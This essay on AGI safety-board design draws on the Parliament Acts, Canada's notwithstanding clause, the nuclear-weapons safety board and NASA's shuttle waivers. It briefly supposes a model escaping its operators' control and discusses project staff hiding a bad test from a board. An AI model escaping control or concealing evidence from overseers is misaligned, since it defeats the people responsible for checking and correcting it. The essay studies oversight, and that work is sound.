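Seven Acts became law over the Lords' refusal between 1914 and 2004.

| Act | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales | Took effect in 1920, after the war |
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Gave Ireland its own parliament | Never took effect |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Cut the Lords' delay to about a year | Still in force |
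| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allowed British trials for Nazi-era war crimes | One conviction, in 1999 |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduced voting by party list | Used that June |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Equalised the age of consent for gay men | In force from 2001 |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting wild mammals with dogs | In force from 2005 |

The override was used seven times in nine decades. That rate gives no sign that each use made the next noticeably easier, although four of the seven came after 1990. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* also describes the procedure as rarely used.

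The Irish case shows that a delay can make a dispute worse by giving objectors time to organise, including for armed resistance. The Commons first passed the bill in January 1913. While the government waited to pass it twice more, unionists in Ulster, who opposed rule from Dublin, raised a volunteer army and smuggled in rifles. The bill became law in September 1914, after the First World War had begun, and Parliament immediately suspended it.

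A government can use an override to weaken the veto itself, as Britain's did with the 1949 Act. The Lords refused the shorter delay twice in 1948, and the Commons passed it under the 1911 Act anyway. Opponents of the hunting ban later argued that this was unlawful, but Britain's highest court rejected the argument in 2005. A president with a similar power could override the board's objection to a shorter waiting period, then use the shorter period for everything else. To prevent this, the law would have to exclude its own terms from the override.

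Ironically, as UK Parliament notes, the nationalisation of iron and steel did not need the new Act in the end. The Lords did not block it, and in return the government agreed to postpone the takeover until after the next general election, which gave voters a chance to stop it.

### How often governments gave way

In the case of all seven Acts, the delay failed to change the government's mind, and the procedure excludes most compromises because the second bill has to match the first. *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (Russell and Sciara, 2008) examines what happened after the Lords voted against Labour governments from 1999 onwards. The government could ask the Commons to reverse every defeat, but it accepted about four in ten, at least in substance, including some on important policies.

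Even that figure leaves out the concessions ministers made to avoid losing a vote. Russell, Gover and Wollter (2016), in *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?*, followed more than 4,000 proposed amendments to 12 bills. Ministers had proposed nearly all the amendments that passed, but many of the substantive changes responded to pressure from Parliament.

The "four in ten" figure is not a good estimate of the share of an AI board's refusals that would hold. Most of these defeats changed part of a bill, and a minister can accept an amendment and still have the law. Accepting a halt to a training run is a larger concession. The Lords also consider what ministers might accept when they choose their votes, which raises their success rate.

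The dispute over detaining terrorism suspects is a closer parallel, because ministers thought national security was at stake. In June 2008 the Commons voted by 315 to 306 to let the police hold suspects for 42 days without charge. The Lords rejected the proposal in October by 309 to 118, and the government dropped it the same day. Ministers could have tried again in the next session, but they would have needed to win another Commons vote, and they had won the first by nine.

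A 2006 compromise over identity cards postponed the decision until after an election. The Lords repeatedly voted against requiring people to take a card when they renewed their passports, and the government eventually let applicants decline the card until 2010. A new government took office that year and abolished the scheme before it became compulsory.

The assisted dying bill of 2025 came closest to a direct test of whether time changes a decision. It would have let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek medical help to end their lives. The Commons passed it in June 2025 by 314 votes to 291. It then ran out of time in the Lords after a group of peers proposed hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, 2026). Another MP revived the proposal, but the Commons voted it down in September 2026 (PoliticsHome, *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill*,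 2026), by 286 to 270 (Zhu, *Assisted dying bill's defeat is a victory for human dignity*, 2026).

The number of MPs in favour had fallen by 44 and the number against by five. The delay therefore did more than postpone the result, although the totals do not show how many supporters had changed their minds and how many had stayed away. The bill came from an individual MP and not from the government, so party leaders did not tell MPs how to vote. MPs could therefore change their minds more easily than a president who had publicly backed a training run.

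In the terrorism and assisted dying cases, the delay was valuable because someone had to win another vote. A waiting period before a president's override takes effect would not require one. The president would wait, perhaps learn more, and then go ahead. The British record is therefore better evidence for making a second body confirm an override after the wait than for the wait alone.

### Restraint by an unelected house

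The Lords may rarely use their power because they are unelected, not because the delay is well designed. *Parliament Act*, an explainer on the procedure, describes the Salisbury Convention, under which the Lords do not unduly block policies from the governing party's election manifesto. If the Lords avoid disputes they would lose, the count of seven Acts is weak evidence of how willing governments are to override them.

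A change in the Lords' membership supports this explanation. In 1999 Parliament removed most of the members who had inherited their seats. Their formal powers stayed the same, but the Lords defeated the Labour government more often in the following years. They seem to have felt more entitled to object, although the government's policies and the balance between the parties also changed.

The Lords can still veto most regulations that ministers make under existing laws, but they have done so only a handful of times since the Second World War. In October 2015 they voted only to delay cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low pay. The chancellor dropped the cuts a month later, but the government also commissioned a review, which recommended replacing the veto with a power to ask the Commons to think again. Ministers did not pursue the change, and the veto survived partly because the Lords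 so rarely use it.

An AI safety board would also be unelected, and a president might have won office promising to beat China to AGI. If the board treated that promise as the Lords treat a manifesto, it would hold back from vetoing the steps that worried it most. Overrides would then be rare because of the board's restraint rather than because of deterrence.

### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, lets the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law applies notwithstanding certain Charter rights. These include freedom of religion and expression, legal rights such as protection from unreasonable searches, and equality rights. The declaration must name the rights it sets aside. The Library of Parliament (2018) notes that the declaration must be in an Act, so a premier cannot issue one alone, but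 an ordinary majority can pass it.

The clause cannot override some Charter rights, including the rights to vote, to move between provinces and to minority-language schooling. The Charter therefore gives courts a veto that legislatures can override for some rights but not for others. In 2021 Ontario used the clause to protect limits on political advertising after a court had struck them down for restricting free expression. Judges later struck the limits down again because they also violated voting rights, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in 2025.

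Provincial and territorial governments had invoked the notwithstanding clause 26 times by 2026, counting bills they later withdrew but not renewals. The federal government has never used it.

| Province or territory | 1982–2017 | 2018–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 10 (the last in 2005) | 4 (2019, 2022, 2025, 2026) |
| Saskatchewan | 1 (1986) | 2 (2018, 2023) |
| Alberta | 2 (1998, 2000) | 2 (both 2025) |
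| Ontario | 0 | 3 (2018, 2021, 2022) |
| New Brunswick | 0 | 1 (2019) |
| Yukon | 1 (1982) | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |

Outside Quebec, governments invoked the clause about once every nine years before 2018 and nearly once a year afterwards. Counts differ because one Act can contain several declarations. In *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*, Koshan counts Alberta's two Acts of 2025 as four uses in a single month.

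Other provinces did not follow Quebec in using the notwithstanding clause repeatedly, and the reaction to one of Quebec's uses may have helped deter them. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a Quebec law that required commercial signs to be in French only, and Quebec used the clause to keep restrictions on other languages. Three English-speaking ministers resigned, and anger in other provinces helped defeat a constitutional agreement meant to reconcile Quebec with the rest of Canada. In 1998 Alberta's government used the clause in a bill to limit compensation for people whom the province had forcibly sterilised, but public outcry made it withdraw the bill almost at once.

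This does not fit the cost model's version of habituation, in which each override reduces the political penalty for the next one by the same fraction. The penalty outside Quebec apparently rose after 1988 and stayed high for years. Then several provinces began using the clause within a short time.

### A strike in Ontario and a strike in Alberta

Using an override hurt Ontario's government within days. In October 2022 the government introduced a bill that imposed a contract on about 55,000 education workers and banned them from striking, with fines of up to $4,000 a day. The government invoked the notwithstanding clause in the bill because the Supreme Court of Canada had recognised a constitutional right to strike in 2015. The legislature passed the bill on 3 November, within four days of its introduction.

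The workers walked out anyway the next day, closing schools, and other unions threatened to join them. On 7 November the premier, Doug Ford, promised to repeal the law if the strike ended. The legislature repealed it a week later and declared that it had never been in force. The school closures had forced Ford to back down, but his party still won the next provincial election.

Alberta tried nearly the same thing three years later and kept its law. In October 2025 it ordered about 51,000 striking teachers back to work, imposed an agreement and used the clause to protect the law. Koshan adds that the government tried to stop the courts from hearing any challenges. Union leaders talked of a general strike, but the teachers returned to their classrooms. Within weeks the government introduced a bill that used the clause again to protect three laws affecting transgender people.

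The two provinces used the same clause for the same purpose, and how much this hurt each government depended mainly on whether the people affected refused to obey. The staff of an AGI project might have similar leverage if the president needed their labour. They would have less of it as AI systems took over more of the research, and they could find it harder to organise if the project were classified.

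Most other recent uses of the clause did governments little political harm. Premiers François Legault of Quebec and Scott Moe of Saskatchewan won re-election after using it. About half of the bills that have used the clause since 2018 passed in under a month, and many took less than a week, which left little time for the debate that a declaration was supposed to prompt.

### Overrides before anyone has objected

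A legislature can attach the clause to a new law before any court has considered it. In nine of the 12 uses since 2018, no court had found that the law violated the Charter, although judges had already put on hold Saskatchewan's rules on pupils' pronouns and part of Alberta's restrictions on transgender healthcare. The most sweeping use was in Quebec, which from 1982 to 1985 put the clause into every new law and added it to all its existing ones, in protest at a constitution it had not accepted. This was closer to a waiver than an override, because it set aside objections that nobody had yet made.

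An override loses most of its value as a record if the legislature uses it before a court has ruled. The public then has no judges' reasons to compare with the politicians', and sees only that the government expects trouble in court. For example, Quebec immediately attached the clause to Bill 21, its 2019 law that bans some public workers, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, argues that by doing so Quebec implicitly admitted that the law breached the Charter.

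Canadians disagree about whether using the clause before a court has ruled is an abuse. Canadian HR Reporter's *Use of notwithstanding clause 'normalized as legitimate option' by government* covers a report whose author believes the Charter's drafters did not envisage such use. The Hub argues that overriding in advance has been the historical norm. Both sides can cite Peter Lougheed, the Alberta premier who championed the clause. He wanted elected politicians to have the last word on major policy questions, but in 1991 he proposed banning use of the clause before a court had ruled.

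For an AGI project, the equivalent would be an order that all training runs in the next year may proceed whatever the board finds. The board would have little reason to spend weeks on a safety case, and the president would never have to answer a specific warning. An override clause could prevent this by making an override valid only if it cited a refusal the board had already issued, with reasons.

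### The ruling on Bill 21

Canada's constitution contains no such requirement. On 27 November 2026, in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21. Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used the clause validly. All seven agreed that the law could not stop members of Quebec's legislature from covering their faces, because this ban interfered with democratic rights, which the clause cannot override.

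CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner as saying that a valid override is not subject to a prior court decision or "any substantive justification requirement". A legislature can therefore override rights in advance without giving reasons. This procedure is weaker than a ministerial direction, except that the legislature must vote publicly.

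The Supreme Court judges split over whether a court may declare that a protected law breaches the Charter even though the law stays in force. Four said it may. Saskatchewan's appeal court had earlier taken the same view and Quebec's had rejected it, as Langlois' *UR Pride case* explains. Mach (2026), in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports one judge's view that such declarations would tell citizens, before they vote, how their representatives have overridden their rights. Lawyers who want to restrain the clause expect the ruling to encourage more challenges.

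The court issued no declaration against Bill 21, however, because only three judges would have granted one. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the four judges' view is binding, because two of them would have struck down parts of the law on other grounds and a third, Sheilah Martin, did not need to decide the point. Martin has since retired, so she will not be among the nine judges who hear Saskatchewan's appeal on the same question in March 2027. Calgary Dispatch's *Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec's Bill 21* (2026) notes that the decision also matters for Alberta's recent laws.

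A declaration would put the missing objection on record without stopping the law. A safety board could have a similar power to publish its findings after a president overrode its veto, or at least to share them with people who have security clearance. The embarrassment might discourage a president from overriding the board again, but the findings would come too late to prevent an irreversible step.

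### Whether the five-year limit works

The time limit on a declaration matches a legislature's maximum term, so voters can elect a new legislature before the declaration comes up for renewal. Quebec's sign law is the best example of the limit working as intended. In 1993, after criticism from the United Nations Human Rights Committee, the same government that had used the clause rewrote the law to allow other languages and let the declaration lapse.

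Renewal became routine in less prominent cases. By 2024 Quebec had renewed the declarations on several pension laws from 1986 seven times each. It also renewed the declaration on Bill 21, a much more prominent law, in 2024. Renewal takes only a simple majority, as the first use does. Some of the negotiators in 1981 wanted to require a majority of at least 60 per cent, but the final text left that requirement out. Bruce Ackerman's emergency scheme, which requires a larger majority for each renewal, would have made renewal harder.

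Expiry also suits laws better than training runs. When a declaration lapses, the right applies again and a court can strike down the law, whereas a model trained under an override still exists after the override lapses. An expiry date would stop the president from relying on the same override for the next model, but it could not recall weights that the project had already published.

### Habituation or a quarrel about who decides

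Blog of the APA's *Combating Canada's Notwithstanding Clause* (2025) treats the rise in the clause's use since 2018 as a failure of political restraint, because governments now use it regularly without serious backlash. Repeated use within provinces supports this. Alberta used the clause twice in one autumn, and Eyre's *Here's how the notwithstanding clause can save Canadian democracy* (2026) reports that Alberta's premier was considering another use in 2026. BCCLA's *We're Notwithstanding for This* traces Quebec's ban on religious symbols from 2019 through extensions in 2025, which covered even school volunteers, and 2026, with each law building on what the previous one had made normal.

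Eyre sees the clause as a democratic counterweight to judges, which on her view was never meant to be used rarely. Lougheed and Allan Blakeney, the Saskatchewan premier who also fought for the clause, later complained that politicians used it too little. Courts have also extended the Charter's reach. Ontario in 2022 and Alberta in 2025 used the clause in response to a right to strike that the Supreme Court of Canada had refused to recognise in 1987. More overrides could therefore mean that judges object to more things, just as the number of ministerial directions depends on how often officials object.

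Judges have also been wrong by their own system's standards. Saskatchewan used the notwithstanding clause in 1986 and 2018, and Ontario introduced a bill to use it in 2018, each time in response to a court ruling. Higher courts later rejected all three rulings, so the legislatures were not ignoring sound warnings.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The right to strike accounts for two of the uses since 2018, but not for why governments pass these bills so quickly or invoke the clause before a judge has found anything wrong. Habituation better explains the speed, but it does not explain why the other provinces took more than three decades to follow Quebec.

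The democratic defence of an override is weaker for an AI safety veto than for the notwithstanding clause. Canadians can reasonably disagree about whether a teacher should be allowed to wear a headscarf, and an elected legislature has a good claim to settle it. Whether a model will escape its operators' control is mostly a question of fact, and winning an election gives a president no special authority on it. The president has a better claim to decide how much risk the country should accept to stay ahead of a rival, but that decision depends on an estimate of the risk.

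## The nuclear weapons safety board whose advice can be refused in writing

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to assess risks at the sites where the Department of Energy (DOE) builds, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons. Officials had put production ahead of safety there during the Cold War, and after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers doubted that DOE could police itself. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, counts about 100 defence nuclear facilities at ten sites. DNFSB oversees them with about 110 staff.

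The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) cannot stop work or fine anyone. It advises the Energy Secretary, who may refuse the advice but must give written reasons. This is a "comply or explain" rule rather than an overridable veto, but in other ways the board resembles an AGI project's safety board more closely than the British and Canadian cases do. The programme is secret, the subject is technical safety, and the official who can refuse the advice is a member of the president's cabinet.

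### How a Secretary refuses advice

The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), section 2286d of title 42.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Draft recommendation | DNFSB sends it to the Secretary for comment | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Publication | DNFSB publishes the final version and invites comments | Promptly |
| First answer | Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part | 45 days after publication, or up to 90 if DNFSB agrees |
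| Reply to a rejection | DNFSB reaffirms or revises its advice | None |
| Final decision | Secretary | 30 days after DNFSB's reply |
| Reasons | Secretary publishes them and reports to six committees of Congress | None |
| Plan for the accepted parts | Secretary | 90 days after publishing the final decision, or 135 with notice to Congress |
| Completion | Secretary | One year after the plan, or a report to Congress on the delay |

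A Secretary who wants to refuse therefore has to do so twice, with DNFSB's reply in between. Ministerial directions have no second round. But the disputed work can continue throughout, so the department loses no production during the months the procedure takes, and the delay cost D in the cost model is zero.

Accepting a recommendation does not fully commit the Secretary to carrying it out, either. If doing so is impracticable for budgetary reasons, or would affect the Secretary's ability to meet the yearly nuclear stockpile requirements, the Secretary can instead report this to the president and the committees.

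If DNFSB judges that a threat to public health and safety is imminent or severe, it can send its recommendation to the president and the Secretary at the same time. The Secretary adds an opinion, and the president accepts or rejects the advice. The president must then promptly give the six committees the decision and the reasons for it. Kovacs found that most statutes that give presidents power lack such an express duty to explain. However, the president has no deadline for deciding, and the process gives DNFSB no chance to respond to a refusal.

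Classified information is exempt from the publication requirements but not from the reports to Congress. The exemption covers a limited share of DNFSB's work, much of which concerns fire sprinklers, ventilation and ageing buildings. In an AGI project, the exemption might cover nearly everything, leaving the congressional committees as the only outside readers.

### The record since 1989

DNFSB issued most of its recommendations early. Its *About Board Recommendations* lists 49 from 1990 to 2007, of which 36 were closed and 13 still open. Their numbering shows that 31 date from the first five years. DNFSB had issued 50 by 2009 and about a dozen more after that, only four of them since 2016. A recommendation can contain several demands, and DNFSB's *Recommendations* counted 227 in the first 50.

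The decline began long before any outright refusal, so refusals cannot have caused it. The DNFSB can also send a less formal letter that requires the department to report or give a briefing. According to GAO, the board sent 20 letters about safety problems in fiscal year 2024, and half of them required an answer.

The department accepted nearly all the recommendations, at least in principle. Library of Congress' *DNFSB*, a history of the board's first 20 years, calls the authority DNFSB exerted "effectively action-forcing". The department planned large-scale tests of the mixing vessels in a nuclear waste plant at Hanford, in Washington state. It also completed a plan for the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, and DNFSB closed the related recommendation in January 2025.

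In 2019, the department refused a recommendation on tritium safety. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch, called the refusal unprecedented. It was the first refusal of a whole recommendation, but the department had refused parts of earlier ones, and the law requires the same second round and published reasons for partial refusals.

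| Recommendation | First answer | DNFSB's reply | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010-1, safety analysis | Partly accepted, February 2011 | Reaffirmed with clarifications, April 2011 | Partly accepted, May 2011 |
| 2019-2, tritium facilities | Refused in full, September 2019 | Reaffirmed, December 2019 | Refused in full, January 2020 |
| 2020-1, nuclear safety rules | Partly accepted, June 2020 | Revised and reaffirmed, June 2021 | Accepted, September 2021 |

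Recommendation 2010-1 concerned the radiation dose that a person at the edge of a site might receive in a severe accident. DNFSB wanted the department to affirm that safety equipment must keep this dose from approaching 25 rem, about 40 times what the average American receives in a year. The Secretary, Steven Chu, agreed with the aim and promised that all new facilities would meet the figure. But a few existing facilities could not meet it in some accident scenarios, and Chu wanted to rely on other precautions there.

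The second round helped in this case. The department had feared that DNFSB was demanding a numerical risk assessment, but the board's reply made clear that it was not, according to the decision in the Federal Register (2011). Chu still accepted the board's advice only in part, but he agreed that the clarifications would let the department write a plan that satisfied both sides.

DNFSB and the department can also disagree about whether advice has been refused, so a count of refusals would depend on whose description it used. The board counted two parts of its advice on the Hanford waste plant as rejected, including a demand for nearly full-size tests to check a computer model. The department answered that it had not yet concluded that it needed data from such tests.

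Energy secretaries have used different labels for much the same response to the board. In 2011 Secretary Steven Chu would not promise a particular outcome from a revision of the department's safety standard, and he called his response a partial acceptance. In DOE's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), a later secretary, Jennifer Granholm, made a similar reservation about future rules but called her response an acceptance. She also maintained that the existing rules already gave adequate protection.

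What the department does after accepting advice matters more than the acceptance itself. In 2014 it issued a new version of the standard at issue in Recommendation 2010-1, but DOE's *Department of Energy Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) confirms that there is no department-wide schedule for moving facilities from the 1994 version to the new one. For Recommendation 2020-1, the department set 17 milestones and completed 11 before October 2024, then gave notice that three others would be late.

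The acceptance rate for DNFSB's advice, above 90 per cent, is far higher than the one in five refusals that held in the cost model, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the board's advice is for better analysis, equipment or procedures, which the department can promise without halting production. A Secretary who can accept advice and then carry it out slowly has little reason to refuse it openly. If an AI safety board approved steps on conditions, a president could likewise accept every condition and meet some of them late.

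### Tritium at Savannah River

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. The department handles it at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. On 11 June 2019 DNFSB warned that an accident there could expose a significant number of people to doses high enough to cause acute radiation sickness or death. Its Recommendation 2019-2 called for stronger safety controls and better safety management.

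Lisa Gordon-Hagerty refused the whole recommendation on the Secretary's behalf on 10 September. She was the administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes nuclear weapons. She argued that existing programmes gave adequate protection, that improvements already under way dealt with DNFSB's concerns, and that further measures would duplicate and delay them. A planned new building, designed to withstand earthquakes, would replace the oldest one.

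DNFSB reaffirmed its advice on 5 December. It acknowledged that the department's plans were aimed at the right problems but did not think they would fully protect workers in the near or long term. Gordon-Hagerty repeated her answer on 3 January 2020, a day before the deadline. In its *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020), NNSA complained that DNFSB had offered no substantive new information.

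The official reasons for the final decision became public on 11 June 2020, exactly a year after the recommendation and more than five months after the decision. That was too late for anyone to use them to influence the decision. An AGI statute could avoid this by letting an override take effect only after the president has sent the reasons to those entitled to read them.

Another problem was that the Secretary did not sign the refusal, although the law assigns the final decision to the Secretary. Gordon-Hagerty signed it under delegated authority, and her agency was responsible for the tritium facilities, so the head of the programme that DNFSB had criticised gave the final answer to the criticism. British ministers, by contrast, normally have to sign directions themselves. DNFSB could have required the president to decide by declaring the threat imminent or severe, but it used the ordinary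 procedure.

DNFSB could still demand reports. In October 2023 it required the department to report every year on its progress in upgrading safety systems at the tritium facilities and in protecting nearby workers from accidents such as a fire started by an earthquake. DNFSB describes this requirement as a result of the department's 2019 refusal of its recommendation to improve safety. The department missed the 4 April 2026 deadline without explanation.

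### The access requests that the department denied in 2026

The missed tritium report was part of a wider dispute over access to information. By law, DNFSB must tell Congress every six months which of its written requests for access the Secretary has denied. In January 2026 DNFSB (2026) reported delays but no formal denials. In its next report, on 10 July, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials and called its difficulties with access the most significant in its history.

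Several of the eight involved information that DNFSB's staff had routinely received for years. NNSA excluded the staff from a regular safety call with its sites and from meetings to plan experiments with nuclear material in Nevada. It stopped sending weekly reports from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. It also removed the parts of the Nevada reports and schedules that it believed concerned facilities outside DNFSB's remit.

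NNSA had approved requests to permanently exempt two facilities at Pantex from the department's basic nuclear safety requirements. DNFSB asked for the technical reviews behind the approvals so that it could judge whether the exemptions were sound. NNSA refused because the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

The department left other requests unanswered, and DNFSB treats the long delays as denials. DNFSB's staff had begun reviewing the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be extremely dangerous. On 11 March NNSA stopped supporting the review while it considered whether DNFSB had jurisdiction, and it had given no answer by July. The staff had also asked by December 2025 for a list of regulations that the department might let expire. In May 2026 the department issued a rule adding expiry dates to several regulations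 without having supplied the list.

DNFSB wrote to the Secretary, Chris Wright, on 29 April and asked for a response within 30 days, but had received none by 10 July. In the first half of the year, the department answered three of DNFSB's formal demands for reports but met none of the outstanding commitments in its plans for carrying out accepted recommendations.

The dispute was still going on in November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on the missing Nevada reports, schedules and databases in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. DNFSB was still issuing warnings about what it could see. In August, Horwath (2026) described a June fire in a sealed box for handling plutonium in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*. DNFSB counted it as the fourth preventable fire of this kind at Los Alamos since 2023.

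### The department's case

The department gave its reasons in a memorandum to its site managers dated 10 March 2026, which DNFSB attached to its April letter. Two senior officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, wrote that the department must cooperate fully with everything the law authorises DNFSB to do. But they complained that DNFSB's staff sometimes went beyond the law, and said the department had to protect the confidential deliberations of the president and the Secretary. They told managers to withhold drafts of new safety standards and not to treat non-nuclear buildings or the safety of the weapons themselves as part of DNFSB's remit. Managers who doubted whether a request was lawful were to provide nothing until headquarters had reviewed it.

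Some of this is reasonable. DNFSB has no authority over non-nuclear buildings, and officials may speak less frankly about a draft if outsiders will read it. The department also did not cut DNFSB off completely. In its own 2026 report, it counts more than 3,000 documents supplied in response to 181 requests, 12 meetings or briefings, and 13 completed answers to demands for reports.

Those figures are consistent with DNFSB's complaint because they cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and DNFSB says the number of unmet requests has been growing since October 2025. For example, the department delivered its yearly report on preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions in March 2025 but missed the next one, due in January 2026.

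On the law, DNFSB has the better argument. The statute entitles it to the information that "the Board considers necessary", and lets the Secretary refuse access only to individuals who lack a security clearance or do not need the information for their work. As DNFSB (2026) points out in its April letter, Congress forbade it to publish protected "deliberative process information", a rule that would make little sense if it could not receive such information. The memorandum cites the clause that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from DNFSB's functions, but omits the next sentence, which entitles DNFSB to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its functions.

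The memorandum is a form of reclassification. Officials stopped DNFSB's review of the electrical testers by asking whether the testers fell within the board's remit, without disputing its findings. One remedy in the cost model was to let the board decide which matters fall under the gate. Congress had given the board roughly that power over access to information, and the department withheld the information anyway. A board with the legal right to decide its own remit therefore still needs a way to enforce its decision.

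### A board with one member

DNFSB should have five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It has not had all five since 2017. Most formal decisions require a quorum of three, which DNFSB lacked from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost again in January 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers left in October 2025, making Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, the only member. Lee signed the April letter and the July report.

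Since January 2026, after a year without a quorum, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has been unable to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Its advice never bound the Department of Energy, but only a formal recommendation obliges the Secretary to answer by a deadline and publish reasons for refusing. The department has had no new recommendations to refuse since the lapse, so a count of refusals would misleadingly make 2026 look better than 2019.

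Some officials also used the vacancies as an excuse, telling DNFSB that the department had not answered certain requests because the board lacked a quorum. The department's legal duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. Only months earlier, department officials had assured GAO that the state of the board did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it.

The effect of an empty seat depends on whether work can continue without the board's approval. Work at the weapons sites continues without DNFSB's consent, so the president loses nothing by leaving seats empty. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, an AGI project could not take a major step without a supermajority, so a president in a hurry would have to fill the seats. That president would probably look for members likely to say yes, so the statute would still need rules on expertise and party balance like those for DNFSB, which allow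 no more than three members from one party.

### Whether the refusals led to the loss of access

In May 2018, 16 months before the tritium refusal, the department issued an order limiting what DNFSB could see, ProPublica reported. Habituation would predict the reverse sequence, in which the department began to refuse information only after it had refused a recommendation and found that little happened. That August, DNFSB's staff testified that they had already had trouble getting documents about Los Alamos. According to Insurance Journal (2018), department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

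Access improved after the refusal. In December 2019 Congress strengthened DNFSB's right to information and narrowed the Secretary's power to deny it. The department replaced its order in June 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on access in February 2022. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28* reports that the department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022. If the tritium refusal had taught officials that they could ignore DNFSB, they would likely have refused some requests in that period.

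The department did not make a habit of refusing recommendations in full. It ultimately accepted both later recommendations, on nuclear safety rules and on transporting radioactive material at Los Alamos. Two cases are too few to prove much, especially since a new administration made the final decision on both.

A common cause fits the dates better, because both periods of restricted access and the tritium refusal came under Donald Trump's administrations. Both periods also coincided with a push to make more weapons. Scientific American's *White House Hobbles Nuclear Weapons Safety Agency* linked the 2018 limits to Trump's call for new bomb production. In 2026 DNFSB noted that the denials were happening while production rose considerably and the department was rewriting its safety rules. Two episodes under one president are too few to separate the effect of pressure to produce from that of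 the administration's broader resistance to independent agencies.

In 2018, outside reviewers found DNFSB's members so divided that people the board dealt with questioned whether it could do its job. These divisions may have made it easier for the department to refuse the board's advice in the first period.

The pattern resembles the races and wars in the cost model more than habituation. When officials saw more to gain from speed, they refused advice and restricted access. The pressure also seems to have affected several safeguards at once, which the model does not include. An administration that wants an AGI project to go faster could override the board, withhold documents from it and leave its seats empty in the same year, so a statute that deterred only overrides would encourage the other two.

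### What a safety board needs to see

A safety board can use a veto only against dangers it knows about. Much of what the DNFSB lost in 2026 was routine information, such as weekly summaries, schedules and the chance to listen to calls. Its staff had used these to spot problems that nobody had thought to report formally. The equivalents in an AGI project might be training logs, internal test results and engineers' messages about a model's odd behaviour.

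Requiring the project to prove that a step is safe offers some protection against withheld evidence. If the department withholds a document from DNFSB, the work continues, whereas a project that withheld evidence from Hastings-Woodhouse's board might fail to make its safety case. But the project's staff would choose what went into that case. They could submit a persuasive and seemingly complete file that left out one bad test, and a board without its own access to the evidence would not know what to ask for.

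An override clause could therefore apply only when the board had received everything it asked for. If the project withheld anything, the board could certify this, and the president could not override the board's veto until the material arrived. This could badly slow the project if the board asked for too much, so the statute would need someone outside the board and the project to settle disputes quickly.

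Reports to Congress alone are too slow to protect access. Congress took 19 months to change the law after the May 2018 order. In that time, an AGI project could train a new model and use it to build the next one. The protection Congress added did not prevent the 2026 denials.

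## NASA's launch waivers before Challenger and Columbia

DNFSB had no power to stop work, but NASA's safety rules kept a space shuttle on the ground until an official waived them, which officials often did. The shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February 2003. All 14 astronauts aboard the two shuttles died. In both cases, investigators found that managers had come to accept a defect because earlier flights with it had been safe. This record is the strongest evidence for the habituation objection.

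### The joint in Challenger's booster

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Workers joined the segments at the launch site, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" against hot gas. In 1977 a test showed that the pressure of firing bent the joint open instead of closed, which could leave the backup useless. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, objected to the design in memos in 1978 and 1979, and investigators found no reply to either memo.

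NASA graded parts by what would happen if they failed. "Criticality 1R" meant failure could destroy the shuttle but a backup existed, and "Criticality 1" meant there was no backup. In November 1980 NASA graded the booster joint 1R, although according to the same entry nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. On 17 December 1982, after more tests, Marshall changed the grade to Criticality 1.

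The shuttle programme's rules required a backup, so the joint now needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, days before the sixth shuttle flight. Two other officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this, and said people in the programme regarded the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had". The Commission mentions no expiry date or renewal, so this one waiver apparently covered 20 launches, up to and including Challenger's final one.

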